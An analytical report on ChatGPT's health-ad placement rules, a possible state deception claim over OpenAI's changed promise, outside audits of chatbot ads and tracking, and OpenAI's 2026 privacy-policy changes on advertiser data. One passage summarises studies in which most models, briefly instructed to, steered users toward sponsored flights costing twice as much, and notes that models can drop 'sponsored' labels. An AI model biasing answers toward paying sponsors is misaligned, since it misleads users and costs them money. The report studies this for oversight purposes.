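The June policy already allowed OpenAI to approve health advertisers one at a time. In July the company listed the kinds of health business that could apply and limited them to the United States. The changelog gives only the month, but TechWyse's *OpenAI Opens ChatGPT Ads to Some Health and Finance Advertisers*, a marketing agency's blog post, dates the update to July 15. In a note dated July 16 in *AI Advertising is Coming to Healthcare*, Horst (2026) wrote that OpenAI might now consider hospitals, insurers, dentists and others, but that the published policy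 did not yet reflect this. Horst may have missed an update made the day before, or OpenAI may have posted the new text slightly after the date it carries. Horst learned of the change from StackAdapt, an advertising partner, so some in the industry may have known before the public did.

OpenAI revised the policy twice in August, once to clarify the rules on housing and job listings and once to permit ads for legal services, but neither revision concerned health.

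Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* pointed out that OpenAI had never amended its February announcement to match the new rules. The company had updated the post in March, in May and on August 11, each time to report on the expansion of ads. Below the updates, the post still said that ads were not eligible to appear near topics like health, four months after OpenAI had stopped blocking medical advice by default.

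### The placement rules of November 20

The current policy is the first to describe in any detail which health conversations can't carry ads. OpenAI bars ads from conversations about "a sensitive health condition involving a user, their family member, or a close friend" and from those where a specific person is in significant mental distress. A separate heading on personal vulnerability covers any real person's emotional vulnerability or serious instability, with examples including grief, loneliness and "a serious health condition". Other exclusions partly concern health, including those for suicide and self-harm crises, unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and requests for instructions on smoking, vaping or drinking.

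Under the contextual test described earlier, a passing reference "does not necessarily" make a conversation ineligible for ads, so OpenAI can decide either way. The company says that its examples are not exhaustive and that outcomes depend on content and context.

OpenAI's changelog describes the November revision as clarifying existing rules, but the new wording on health both widens and narrows the June text. It widens it by naming relatives and close friends, whom the phrase "personal health conversations" might not have covered. It narrows it by protecting conversations about a *sensitive* condition, since a personal conversation can be about a condition that OpenAI does not consider sensitive. HIV is certainly sensitive and hay fever probably isn't, but the policy has no list or test for deciding cases in between, such as migraine, high blood pressure, infertility and an ordinary pregnancy.

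On its help page for users, OpenAI rules out ads near sensitive topics and gives "personal health", mental health and politics as examples. TechWyse described similar wording in its account of the July update, so by then OpenAI had apparently narrowed "health" to "personal health" in at least one place meant for ordinary users. If the help page still has that sentence, OpenAI promises somewhat more there than in the November policy, because it counts personal health itself as a sensitive topic.

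### The advertiser rules

Health companies may advertise in ChatGPT only with OpenAI's approval, and generally only in the United States. The policy has nine eligible categories:

- hospitals and urgent-care clinics
- health insurers
- dentists
- eye care and eyewear
- medical tests and diagnostic services
- dietary supplements
- medical devices, wearables and health apps for consumers
- cosmetic procedures that are only minimally invasive
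- campaigns to raise awareness of a disease, provided they do not advocate a policy

OpenAI may ask for proof of a license. It refuses ads for unapproved products, experimental therapies, high-risk procedures, unsupported treatment claims, and health products that exploit distress or body image. Prescription drugs do not appear on the list, and Marketing Brew reported in June that drug companies could not yet advertise, although the agency Havas was pressing OpenAI to let them. They may be able to advertise in a limited way through disease-awareness campaigns, which describe a disease and urge people to see a doctor without naming a product. Drug makers often pay for such campaigns, and the policy does not specify who may sponsor one.

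Some health-related products fall under looser rules. Fitness equipment, general nutrition products and supplements widely sold through major retailers may qualify as wellness products if their ads make no medical claims. Diet pills, detox programs and health coaching do not qualify.

The placement and advertiser rules operate separately. Neither an approved hospital nor a furniture shop can advertise beneath a message about the user's tumor, but both can advertise beneath a question about weekend hikes. *WebMD Ignite Introduces ChatGPT Advertising Offering for Health Systems* (Pennic, 2026) reports that WebMD Ignite, a healthcare marketing company, set up the cardiology campaign for an academic medical center. The company tests different messages, locations and "eligible conversational contexts", while OpenAI decides which advertisers and ads to approve and where the ads run. Pennic reports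 that sensitive personal health discussions are off limits but does not list the contexts that remain. General questions about heart health and searches for a cardiologist are obvious candidates, and OpenAI's promise as it stood in February would have excluded both.

### Three messages under the rules

Suppose a user asks, "Which vitamins are hardest to get from food?" On a natural reading, the February promise kept ads away from this question. The November rules allow an ad, because the question involves no one's medical condition and Christianson classed general diet questions as non-sensitive. A supplement company could buy the space. If the user adds that her doctor has just told her she is anemic, she has disclosed a condition of her own that is central to her question. It is then unclear whether an ad can appear, because that depends on whether OpenAI counts anemia as sensitive.

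A second user writes, "Find me a dentist in Columbus who is open on Saturdays." This request can also carry an ad, because dental services are an approved category, the user wants to find a business, and the request reveals very little, since almost everyone needs a dentist. Asking for an HIV clinic or an oncologist would reveal a great deal. The user would not have stated a diagnosis, and the policy does not specify whether an implied one counts. State health-data laws are clearer, because they also cover conditions that a company infers.

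The third message is "My wife starts chemotherapy on Monday. What can I cook that she'll keep down?" OpenAI should show no ad here. Cancer is a sensitive condition under any interpretation, a wife is a family member, and the message also fits the heading on personal vulnerability. The disclosure of her illness outweighs the request for recipes, even though OpenAI used recipes in February as its example of a good subject for ads.

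It is less clear how long that protection lasts. Twenty messages later in the same conversation, the husband might ask which slow cooker to buy. OpenAI assesses a conversation's content and context, which suggests that the illness would still count, but it does not specify whether the whole conversation stays ineligible for ads. If he opens a new chat and asks only about slow cookers, nothing in it is sensitive and an ad can appear. The placement rules do not cover whether OpenAI may use ChatGPT's memory of him or his past chats about the cancer to choose that ad. The only public assurance that it does not came from Asad Awan on OpenAI's podcast.

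All three outcomes also depend on OpenAI's software classifying the message correctly. The company concedes that no review system is perfect and investigates ads that break its rules, but the policy page has no figures on how often ads break them.

### The case for deception

A state would start from the plain meaning of the February sentence. OpenAI told people it would keep ads away from health topics, and stressed the trust they place in ChatGPT "for important and personal tasks". Someone deciding whether to describe a symptom could reasonably find that reassuring. Two months later the company dropped the blanket rule, and five months later it invited hospitals and insurers to apply. It announced neither change in the post containing the promise, although it edited that post three times to describe the growth of ads.

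The test was apparently still running when OpenAI narrowed its promise in April. That would weaken the company's most obvious defense, which is that the promise applied only to the test. On March 26 OpenAI wrote of "the next phase of our pilot", and on May 7 it was still planning to "expand the ads pilot" to other countries. The help page still called the program an "early test" after health advertisers had become eligible.

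The sentence about expanding responsibly gives limited warning that the promise about health would change. It doesn't specify what would expand, so readers could take it to mean more users, more countries or more kinds of ad, all of which OpenAI has since added. It also follows the promise not to show ads to minors as closely as it follows the one about health, and few parents would have read it as notice that OpenAI would start showing ads to children.

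### The case for OpenAI

OpenAI can reply that it never presented the health rule as permanent. The February post closes with a list of what "will always remain true": independent answers, private conversations and meaningful control for users. Neither that list nor the five January principles include keeping ads away from health topics. A reasonable reader of the whole post would see that OpenAI was starting cautiously and said it would adjust as it learned. The original text and the updates at the top of the post are dated, so the original is easier to read as a statement about February than about August.

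OpenAI also published the new rules and stated the April change plainly in a changelog. It revised the help page, where a user with a question about ads is more likely to look than in an old announcement. A state would answer that people do not read advertising policies before asking about a rash, and that the company that made the promise is responsible for explaining any change to it. Records of any notices inside ChatGPT would help to resolve this, since an on-screen message to users in April would help OpenAI's defense far more than a changelog.

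OpenAI's best argument is that the February promise was not material to the people who lost its protection. On this view, the people most likely to have relied on the promise are those who confided something serious, and OpenAI still bars ads from their conversations. The people who lost protection were asking about vitamins or dentists, and most of them would have asked even without the promise. The argument is strong for questions about vitamins but weak for conditions that fall between the trivial and the serious. A woman who discussed her migraines or her attempts to conceive may have cared a good deal about ads, and she cannot tell from the November policy whether they may now appear in her conversations.

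On the public evidence, a deception claim is plausible but fairly narrow. It would be strongest for the months after April when OpenAI left the old sentence uncorrected, and for users whose conditions were personal but not clearly "sensitive". Proof that ads appeared in conversations about those conditions would make the claim much stronger, because without it a state's case would rest mostly on an outdated web page.

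### Changes to promises after people have handed over their data

A company may change its future practices if it gives plain notice, but regulators have been much stricter when a company applies a new practice to data it collected under an earlier, more protective promise.

The leading case is the FTC's 2004 action against Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program. Gateway had promised not to sell, rent or lend customers' personal information without their explicit consent. In 2003 it began renting that information, including the ages and sex of customers' children, to marketers, and then rewrote its privacy policy to permit this. The FTC alleged that the original promise was deceptive and that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was itself an unfair practice. Gateway settled, gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals and agreed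 to get customers' consent before applying any such change to data it had already collected.

The FTC made a similar claim against Facebook in 2011, after the company made public some profile details that users had chosen to restrict. It did so again in 2023 against 1Health, which sold DNA-based health reports. Without notifying existing customers, 1Health had rewritten its privacy policy to let it share customers' data with more kinds of company, including supplement makers. FTC staff warned AI companies in 2024 that quietly amending their terms to allow new uses of data could be unfair or deceptive. State attorneys general have taken the same position. When the bankrupt retailer RadioShack tried to sell its customer records in 2015, Texas and dozens of other states objected that the company had promised never to sell them, and the eventual sale included only a small part of the data.

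These matters ended in settlements, so they reflect regulators' view of the law rather than court rulings. They are still useful to New York because state courts often look to the FTC's interpretations, and because the state's ban on unfair practices took effect in mid-February 2026, about two months before OpenAI lifted the medical block.

The theory fits OpenAI's change only in part. Gateway had promised not to disclose data, whereas OpenAI had promised not to place ads near health topics. If someone asks about vitamins for the first time in May and sees an ad based on that question alone, OpenAI has applied its new rule to new information, so the only issue is whether it gave adequate notice.

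Ads in ongoing conversations are harder for OpenAI to defend. Suppose a woman began a chat about her migraines in February, when OpenAI had promised to keep ads away from health topics, and returned to it in May. If OpenAI then considered migraine non-sensitive, its software could have used her February messages to help choose an ad beneath the latest answer. OpenAI would have used those messages commercially under a different rule from the one she wrote them under, without asking her, which is much closer to the Gateway case.

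Past chats and memory raise the same problem on a larger scale, but OpenAI has a better defense. In February it told users that it would match ads to their past chats, and it did not exempt chats about health. A state would have to argue that people understood the promise to keep ads away from health as a promise not to use what they wrote about health to target ads elsewhere. Many people probably did, and a survey could test this. For chats from before January 2026, when ChatGPT had no ads, the state would have to examine what OpenAI's privacy policies allowed at the time.

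Under some state privacy laws, a state would not need to prove that OpenAI broke a promise. Colorado requires a company to get consent before it uses personal data for a purpose that is neither reasonably necessary to nor compatible with the purposes it originally specified. California has a similar limit that takes account of consumers' reasonable expectations. Under either law, the state would compare the purposes OpenAI had disclosed when a person wrote about an illness with the way its ad system later used those words. The central evidence would be OpenAI's records of when it changed the system and which old chats the system could use.

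## What outside tests of chatbot ads and tracking have found

In 2026, university researchers and marketing companies began testing chatbot advertising by creating accounts, sending prompts, and recording the ads or network traffic that followed. None set out to check whether OpenAI keeps ads out of conversations about a user's own illness, but their results are relevant to several of the company's promises.

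### An audit with 91 simulated users

On August 5, 2026, Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published "The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads", a sock-puppet audit, which uses simulated users in place of real ones. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers built 91 accounts around neighborhoods that differed in income and in racial and ethnic makeup. They used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or fewer than three ads per hundred conversations.

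Retail and information companies placed about 57% of the ads. Most of the ads promoted a company rather than a particular product, and all were clearly separate from ChatGPT's answers, as OpenAI had promised.

The main finding was that accounts associated with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads, regardless of race. The researchers reported an odds ratio of 0.98 for every additional $1,000 of median household income, which means each extra $1,000 lowered the odds of receiving an ad by 2%. This effect is small for a single $1,000 but compounds over larger income differences. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an ad that appears in 3% of conversations has odds of 0.03 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.031.

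Suppose one neighborhood has a median income of $40,000 and another $90,000. At a ratio of 0.98 for each $1,000, the $50,000 gap gives a ratio of 0.98^50, or about 0.36. If accounts in the poorer neighborhood saw ads in 3% of conversations, a figure used only for illustration, accounts in the richer one would see them in about 1.1%. The 0.98 is rounded, and the rounding error compounds over fifty steps, so true values between 0.975 and 0.985 would give results from about 0.9% to 1.4%.

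The ratio doesn't show what caused the difference. Advertisers may have aimed campaigns at certain areas or bid more for the people there, or the simulated accounts in some groups may have had more commercial conversations than those in others. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) found that a Facebook ad for science careers reached fewer women than men, although its targeting was gender-neutral, because other advertisers were paying more to reach women. Something similar could have happened in ChatGPT's auction without anyone at OpenAI deciding to show poorer people more ads. Lurie and her co-authors drew no conclusion about intent.

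They found no statistically significant effect of race, but cautioned that their sample was too small to settle the question. Each account had a single income and race, so both comparisons rest on 91 accounts, regardless of how many conversations each account held. The income figures are also for neighborhoods, and real users may be richer or poorer than their neighbors.

In October, *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) brought the question of who sees ads to a policy audience at the Brookings Institution. For the attorneys general, the income pattern is more a lead to investigate than grounds for a legal claim. OpenAI never promised to show everyone the same number of ads, so the pattern is not deceptive, and an unfairness claim would need evidence of injury. Extra ads for expensive loans would support that claim better than extra ads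 for groceries.

### Ads on health-related prompts

SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing software, tested 50,006 ChatGPT prompts in the United States on July 23. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports that 12,974 of them, or 25.94%, produced an ad. The company sorted the prompts into 20 subject categories of about 2,500 each. In healthcare, 28.69% of prompts produced an ad, or roughly 700.

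All the prompts were commercial, meaning their wording suggested an interest in buying something. SE Ranking's published examples include "best dating apps for serious relationship" and "star ledger newspaper subscription". A healthcare equivalent might be a request for the best electric toothbrush or a cheap dental plan. SE Ranking did not publish the full list, so outsiders cannot check how many of its healthcare prompts mentioned an illness, or how many mentioned the user's own illness.

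The 28.69% figure therefore doesn't show that OpenAI broke its placement rules, as Search Engine Journal also concluded. Since April, those rules have allowed ads in many conversations about health, such as a request for a toothbrush. Category names can be misleading. SE Ranking's figure for news and politics was 28.76%, and OpenAI bars ads near political content, but many of the prompts in that category were from people looking for newspaper or newsletter subscriptions.

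The count is more useful as evidence about the February promise, which was still in OpenAI's announcement on July 23. Hundreds of ads in a single day's sample contradicted that promise, unless SE Ranking's healthcare category contained almost nothing that an ordinary reader would call health. Most of these ads were also related to their prompts. When SE Ranking compared the meaning of each ad with that of its prompt, only 5% of the healthcare ads were no closer than a random pairing, compared with 14.35% of all ads. A state could use such a count to show that the promise no longer described the product, but it would be less help in proving that the promise was material to the people who saw the ads.

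Deda also compared ChatGPT with AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, which showed ads on only 2.64% of healthcare prompts. Search Engine Journal called this comparison loose because SE Ranking had chosen the keywords to trigger Google ads and collected the Google results 23 days earlier. The choice of keywords should, if anything, have raised Google's figure, so it doesn't explain the gap. Deda suggested a more plausible explanation, that Google has had two decades to develop restrictions on sensitive subjects. Consumer-protection law doesn't require OpenAI to match Google's ad policies.

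Ad rates depend heavily on what the tester asks. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, reported that the marketing company Evertune found ads in about 13% of more than 400,000 responses, with a low of 6.7% for prompts about games. Evertune's overall rate is half of SE Ranking's and more than four times the rate in the academic audit. The tests also used different dates and accounts, and the same prompt can produce an ad in one session and none in the next. Both companies sell services to marketers, and SE Ranking's include tracking ads in ChatGPT, which gives it a reason to make those ads look important. Its basic counts are still believable because it explained its method and acknowledged that they were a snapshot.

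SE Ranking's data also allows a weak test of OpenAI's promise that ads do not influence answers. The answer cited the advertiser's website in 3.63% of cases and mentioned the brand in 4.44%. These figures might be higher if OpenAI were selling favorable mentions. But some advertisers would appear in answers on their merits, and SE Ranking did not compare answers to the same prompts with and without ads, so a small bias could easily go unnoticed.

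The company also bought ads, which drew more than 97,000 views and 1,263 clicks in about two weeks. It could not see which conversations the ads had appeared in, which supports OpenAI's promise about privacy from advertisers.

Every ad in SE Ranking's sample appeared alone below the answer. That may be out of date, since *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reported in October that OpenAI was testing ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a request.

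### What chatbots send to other companies

In April 2026, four researchers at the University of California, Davis, measured the data that leaves a user's browser when using 20 popular chatbots (Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026, *Tracking Conversations*). They opened a new account on each one, typed "pregnancy test near me" and recorded the traffic from the Chrome browser until the chatbot had finished answering. They then searched the recordings for the prompt, words from it, the address and identifying code of the chat, and the account holder's name and email. They also searched for encoded and hashed versions, which a company might use to disguise an email address and still match it with other records.

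Seventeen of the chatbots sent information to at least one outside company. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent readable text from both the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay service that records what visitors see on a page so the site's owner can study how they use it. Genspark also sent the whole prompt to Google to load a map. All three chatbots' privacy policies named some outside recipients but not Clarity.

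ChatGPT did much better. The researchers did not find the prompt or any keyword from it being sent to an outside company. The only content they recorded was a chat identifier, a code in a web address that distinguishes one conversation from another. The code doesn't reveal the subject of a conversation, but a company that receives it more than once can tell that the events belong to the same chat.

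The researchers counted 15 chatbots that shared chat addresses or identifiers with outside companies. That count calls for some caution, because it reaches 15 only if it includes Google's Gemini, which they also found contacted no outside companies. Some of the identifiers they counted may therefore have gone to a chatbot's own provider. They also found the test account's name and email in ChatGPT's headers and cookies, which websites routinely use to recognize a logged-in user. ChatGPT is not among their detailed examples of chatbots that passed such details to other companies.

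The study appears to support OpenAI's promise to keep conversations private from advertisers. Its method could detect leaks of text, since Jazlan and colleagues found three with it. But they tested one prompt in one browser, did not test phone apps, and did not follow an ad to an advertiser's website. They also ran the test when OpenAI's ad business was smaller and simpler, before the company opened its self-serve ad platform in May.

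A more basic limit is that a browser test cannot show whether OpenAI forwards data after receiving it. Some of ChatGPT's analytics traffic went to an address on chatgpt.com and contained fields associated with Datadog, a monitoring company, and Statsig, a product-testing company that OpenAI agreed to buy in 2025. The researchers correctly classified this as traffic to OpenAI.

Seven of the chatbots, including ChatGPT, offered a private or temporary mode. ChatGPT and four others still contacted outside companies in that mode, but the researchers found no content or identity data in the traffic. ChatGPT's Temporary Chats also carry no ads, so they are the option best supported by the evidence for a user who wants to keep a health question away from advertising and tracking.

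### Whether people notice ads in answers

Before ChatGPT had ads, Tang, Sun and colleagues tested a more intrusive format in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024). Their chatbot worked personalized product promotions into the text of its answers. The 179 participants used versions with no ads, unlabeled ads or ads with a disclosure. They often failed to recognize the ads and rated answers with unlabeled ads higher. After learning about the ads, participants found them manipulative and intrusive and trusted the answers less.

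Many participants noticed something unusual. The researchers thought this was partly because 173 participants had used ChatGPT before and could tell that the test chatbot behaved differently. The researchers expected ads to be harder to detect in a more capable mainstream chatbot.

These findings do not apply directly to ChatGPT's labeled ads, which appear outside the answer. They are more relevant to Sponsored Agents, whose replies are themselves advertising. Another result applies to both formats. Participants who wanted to ask about the ads or get rid of them were much more likely to tell the chatbot than to click the disclosure link. ChatGPT's ad controls are in its settings. If a user types "don't use my illness to pick ads" and ChatGPT agrees, the user may think the request has taken effect. The states could ask OpenAI what its system does with such a request.

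Other experiments tested whether a model will favor a sponsor when the company operating it asks. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a follow-up study, summarizes work by Wu and colleagues, who gave 23 models a mild instruction to promote sponsored flights. Most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The follow-up found that briefly asking for a table countered the sponsored recommendations in twelve models, perhaps because a table puts the prices side by side.

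Neither study tested ChatGPT's ad system, and no public evidence suggests that OpenAI gives ChatGPT such instructions. But the experiments show that a company could break a promise of independent answers with a few sentences of instructions, even if its ad and answer systems shared no code or data. Dated copies of ChatGPT's instructions would therefore be better evidence of whether OpenAI keeps that promise than a diagram of the two systems.

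Ads can also reach a chatbot's answers through outside tools. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measured advertising on public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other services. Few of the more than 100,000 servers carried ads, and most of those ads were affiliate links, which earn the operator a commission, and redirects. The model receives any "sponsored" label as ordinary text and can drop it when it answers. It may also send the tool a user's location or preferences before answering. The researchers did not measure whether tools with ads collect more of this information than other tools, which would be the more important question for health data.

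There is little evidence on trust in ChatGPT's actual ads. In Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT*, 83% of 409 people on the research firm's consumer panel were willing to keep using free chatbots with ads. Panelists also objected to companies using or selling their personal data without permission. The 83% figure is consistent with OpenAI's unpublished finding that ads had not reduced trust, but it only measures what people expect to do.

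Neither result establishes whether OpenAI's promise about health was material. A person may accept ads in general but still not tell a chatbot about a diagnosis if she thinks it could affect which ads she sees. A better experiment would show one group the February promise and another the current rules, ask both to write to a chatbot about a health problem, and compare how much they disclose.

### What only OpenAI's records can show

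The most direct outside test of the placement rules would be to send ChatGPT hundreds of messages that reveal a personal illness and count the ads. None of these studies did this, and even a test that found no ads could miss a low failure rate. If a researcher sent 500 such messages and saw no ads, the result would rule out only failure rates above about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If users on the ad-supported plans had ten million such conversations each week, a failure rate of 0.5% would put ads in 50,000 of them.

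Researchers also tend to write messages that are clearly sensitive, while real users may mention "the results" or "my second round" without naming the disease. Mistakes seem most likely with such indirect messages. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights questioned whether any model could reliably recognize sensitive subjects among billions of personal questions.

OpenAI can study these cases in real conversations. Its logs presumably record whether the system judged a conversation suitable for ads, which ad it showed and what data it used. OpenAI has probably also measured how often its classifier misses a sensitive conversation and how often it blocks ads in a harmless one. A stricter setting protects more people but loses ad revenue from harmless conversations. Records of how OpenAI chose the setting, and whether anyone proposed loosening it to sell more ads, would be valuable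 evidence of whether the company has kept its promise to put trust ahead of revenue.

Another gap in the tests is the effect of past chats, because an account created for a test has little history for the ad system to use. Researchers could address this with pairs of accounts. One would discuss migraines for several weeks while the other discussed gardening, and then both would ask the same questions about holidays. *Ads for Agents* cites a 2013 study by Hannak and colleagues that used matched accounts and found personalization in 11.7% of Google search results. With ChatGPT, a consistent difference in ads would suggest that the system had used the health chats. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it had not, because relevant advertisers might not have been bidding that week.

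Outside testers have seen only a small part of the market. The academic audit recorded 191 advertisers and SE Ranking 1,159, while OpenAI reported tens of thousands worldwide at the end of August. A clinic advertising to a narrow audience in one city could easily be missing from both counts. Testers also can't see an advertiser's settings. If an ad for a sleep aid appears, they don't know whether the company asked to reach people discussing jet lag or depression. OpenAI has the context hints that each advertiser submitted and should know which ones it rejected. Those records and the bids could help explain why accounts from poorer neighborhoods received more ads.

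The states would also need to check OpenAI's internal figures. OpenAI might report that its classifier misses only 1% of sensitive conversations, but that figure would depend on who labeled the test conversations and whether they counted migraine or infertility as sensitive. The states would need the labeling instructions and a sample of conversations, with names removed, for their own experts to relabel.

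## The April 2026 privacy policy and the exchange of data with advertisers

Tests in a browser cannot record data that companies exchange directly between their servers. The best public evidence of that exchange is OpenAI's privacy policy and its contracts with advertisers. On April 30, 2026, OpenAI revised its US privacy policy to permit two practices. OpenAI may send identifiers, such as a code stored in a browser cookie, to platforms like Instagram so that it can advertise ChatGPT there. It may also receive records of people's purchases from companies that advertise in ChatGPT. The two practices involve different information and put legal duties on different companies, though news reports sometimes treated them as one.

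### What changed on April 30

Before the revision, OpenAI said it did not sell personal data, share it for "cross-contextual behavioral advertising" or process it for targeted advertising. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms and logs changes to them, preserves that denial from OpenAI's March 2026 policy for the rest of the world in *No Sale or Sharing for Behavioral Advertising*. Its log of the April revision, *Change record* (2026), reports that the main policy had also contained a denial of targeted advertising. A language model wrote the log's summary, but it is credible because OpenAI's policies had contained similar denials since 2023. The advertising trade publication PPC Land (2026) found that the sentence about purchase data was also new.

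The latest version of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) is dated September 10.

| Subject | Before April 30 | From April 30 | From September 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling personal data | Denied | Denied | Denied |
| Sharing data for ads on other companies' sites | Denied | Allowed, to promote OpenAI's own products, unless the user opts out | Same |
| Purchase data from advertisers | Not mentioned | OpenAI "may receive" it, for purposes that include measuring and improving ads | OpenAI receives it, for purposes that include measuring and improving its services as well as ads |
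| Users' ad history and interests | Not listed | Not listed | Listed among the data OpenAI collects on the Free and Go tiers |

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* of May 18 gave better ads as its only example of what purchase data was for. The current wording, from September, would also cover using a person's purchases to improve ChatGPT, which few shoppers would expect.

On May 2, ConductAtlas (2026) logged another addition, a statement that OpenAI does not process sensitive data to infer characteristics about users. The statement has a legal purpose, because California's right to limit the use of sensitive data does not apply to a company that draws no such inferences. It is also specific enough for the states to test. It would be false if OpenAI's software processed a user's chats and then added "diabetes" to her list of ad topics.

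In an article on June 12, the day of the subpoena, ConductAtlas also reported that OpenAI had changed its policy four times in one week and had quietly dropped its data partnerships with advertisers. The claim about the partnerships is probably wrong, because the passage on advertisers' data is in both the May and September versions. The log shows blocks of text of the same size appearing and disappearing every few days, so OpenAI's website may sometimes have shown the tracker another region's policy. The states can avoid this problem by asking OpenAI for its own dated copies.

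### Advertising ChatGPT on other platforms

OpenAI says in a help article that it sends identifiers to selected marketing partners, including social networks and large advertising platforms. An identifier may be a cookie ID, an IP address, or a hashed email address or phone number. OpenAI also sends basic facts, such as whether a person signed up for the free plan or visited a page about one of its products. For example, if a free-plan user has an Instagram account, Instagram's owner, Meta, can compare the identifiers with its own records, find the account and show the user an ad for ChatGPT Pro.

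OpenAI tells users that these identifiers "don't show your real life identity", although the method works only because it lets Meta recognize people it already knows. Hashing turns an email address into a string of letters and numbers that is hard to reverse, but the same address always produces the same string. Meta can therefore hash the addresses it already has and look for a match. FTC staff warned companies in 2024 that hashed data is not anonymous.

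OpenAI's *Cookie policy* lists marketing cookies on chatgpt.com from Meta, Google, TikTok, Reddit, LinkedIn, Bing and Snapchat, among others. Some last a day and others more than a year.

WIRED found the setting that controls this sharing switched on in two free accounts but not in paying users' accounts, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default*. Two accounts are a very small sample, but the finding fits OpenAI's policy, which lets users opt out and does not ask them to opt in. OpenAI told users about the sharing in an email dated April 30. The difference between free and paid accounts makes commercial sense if OpenAI's main aim is to sell upgrades.

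OpenAI spokesperson Taya Christianson said in response to WIRED's report that the company does not share conversations, and the help article extends this assurance to uploaded documents, images and videos. OpenAI told Adweek that it "may share limited identifiers, such as cookie IDs or device IDs", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI expands user data sharing as ChatGPT ad ambitions grow*. The help article also mentions IP addresses and hashed contact details.

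OpenAI's partners receive user data to show OpenAI's ads. Nothing in the policy lets an advertiser buy a list of ChatGPT users. EMARKETER opened its report by writing that OpenAI had begun sharing user data with marketers, which could give the wrong impression.

The assurance about conversations does not settle whether marketing trackers report the addresses of individual chats. Such trackers commonly report the address of the page a person is viewing, and on chatgpt.com that address can contain a code that identifies a particular chat. In their browser tests, Jazlan and colleagues found that outside companies received these codes but no text from the chats. Those tests date from April at the latest, so they may not reflect the sharing that OpenAI announced on April 30. A new test could show whether the marketing trackers run on pages where people chat or only on pages about plans and products.

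### How purchase records reach OpenAI

Conversion data goes the other way, from advertisers to OpenAI. When the woman planning her Santa Fe trip books a cottage after clicking on an ad, the owner can report the booking through a pixel, a small piece of code on the booking page that sends a message from her browser. The owner can also use the Conversions API, which sends the record from the owner's server, where neither she nor an outside tester can observe it. OpenAI announced on May 5, in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), that both tools had recently launched.

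OpenAI's *Conversion Terms* (2026) define conversion data as identifiers, such as email addresses, phone numbers and cookies, together with what people do on an advertiser's websites and apps or in its stores. For the cottages, a record might contain the woman's email address, the time of the booking and the price of four nights. OpenAI can compare the email address with its accounts and check whether she saw or clicked on the ad. If she did, the cottages' report shows one more booking.

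The definition is not limited to people who clicked on an ad or who use ChatGPT. If the site's owner puts the pixel on every page, OpenAI may receive a record of each visitor. The company can presumably do little with a record that matches no account, but its terms do not require it to delete the record.

OpenAI has steadily made these records easier to send and match. *ChatGPT Ads' New Measurement Tools Explained* (O'Neil, 2026), a marketing agency's blog post, reported in August that OpenAI had added Automatic Advanced Matching for website conversions. Meta's feature of almost the same name collects contact details that customers type into forms, and OpenAI's probably works similarly.

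In October, OpenAI announced a larger set of tools in "Building advertising for the way people use AI". According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a news report on the announcement, advertisers can now send conversion data from their existing systems through Hightouch, Tealium and LiveRamp, which move and match customer records. OpenAI also supports ten attribution partners, which estimate which ad led to a sale. One is Kochava, which the FTC sued over its separate location-data business.

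The announcement also covers experiments that compare regions, a method that needs far less personal data. OpenAI is working on these with Haus, Measured and WorkMagic. An advertiser might run ads in Ohio but not Indiana and find that sales rise 8% in Ohio and 5% in Indiana. If the two states are otherwise similar, the ads account for about three percentage points of Ohio's increase, and the advertiser can estimate this without matching purchases to people. A state could cite such experiments as evidence that OpenAI can measure the effect of ads without collecting individual purchase records. OpenAI could reply that small advertisers have too few sales for the method to work.

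### Measurement, targeting and customer lists

OpenAI also uses conversion data to choose ads. It wrote in its May announcement that stronger signals "help us show more relevant ads". It has since introduced bidding based on conversions, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT ads shift from clicks to conversions*. This requires OpenAI's system to predict who is likely to buy, and past purchases help it do so.

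Brands can also upload lists of customers' email addresses to create custom audiences. If the cottages' owner uploads the addresses of last year's guests, OpenAI can look for their accounts and show them an ad for a return visit, or exclude them from a campaign meant for new guests. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published on November 10, require each list to come from the advertiser's own dealings with customers, not from a data broker.

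Neither tool gives advertisers access to conversations. Advertisers cannot see the search queries that OpenAI uses to match ads. *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has no plans to show advertisers which prompts led to an ad. OpenAI's terms also forbid advertisers from using audience tools to identify ChatGPT users or infer sensitive information about them.

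These changes are therefore consistent with OpenAI's promise to keep chats private from advertisers. They are harder to reconcile with its statement that it chooses ads "using information that stays within ChatGPT", because a hotel booking or a customer list comes from outside ChatGPT. If that statement was still on the help page after conversion data began to affect the choice of ads, a state would have a simple deception claim. OpenAI's best answer would be that it meant only that users' information does not leave ChatGPT.

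### What counts as a sale, sharing or targeted advertising

These terms have broader meanings in state privacy acts than in everyday speech. In California, a company sells personal information if it discloses the information to a third party for money "or other valuable consideration", which can include a useful service. Colorado and many other states use a similar definition, while Virginia and a few others count only exchanges for money. California's term "sharing" covers disclosure for cross-context behavioral advertising even if the company gets nothing in return.

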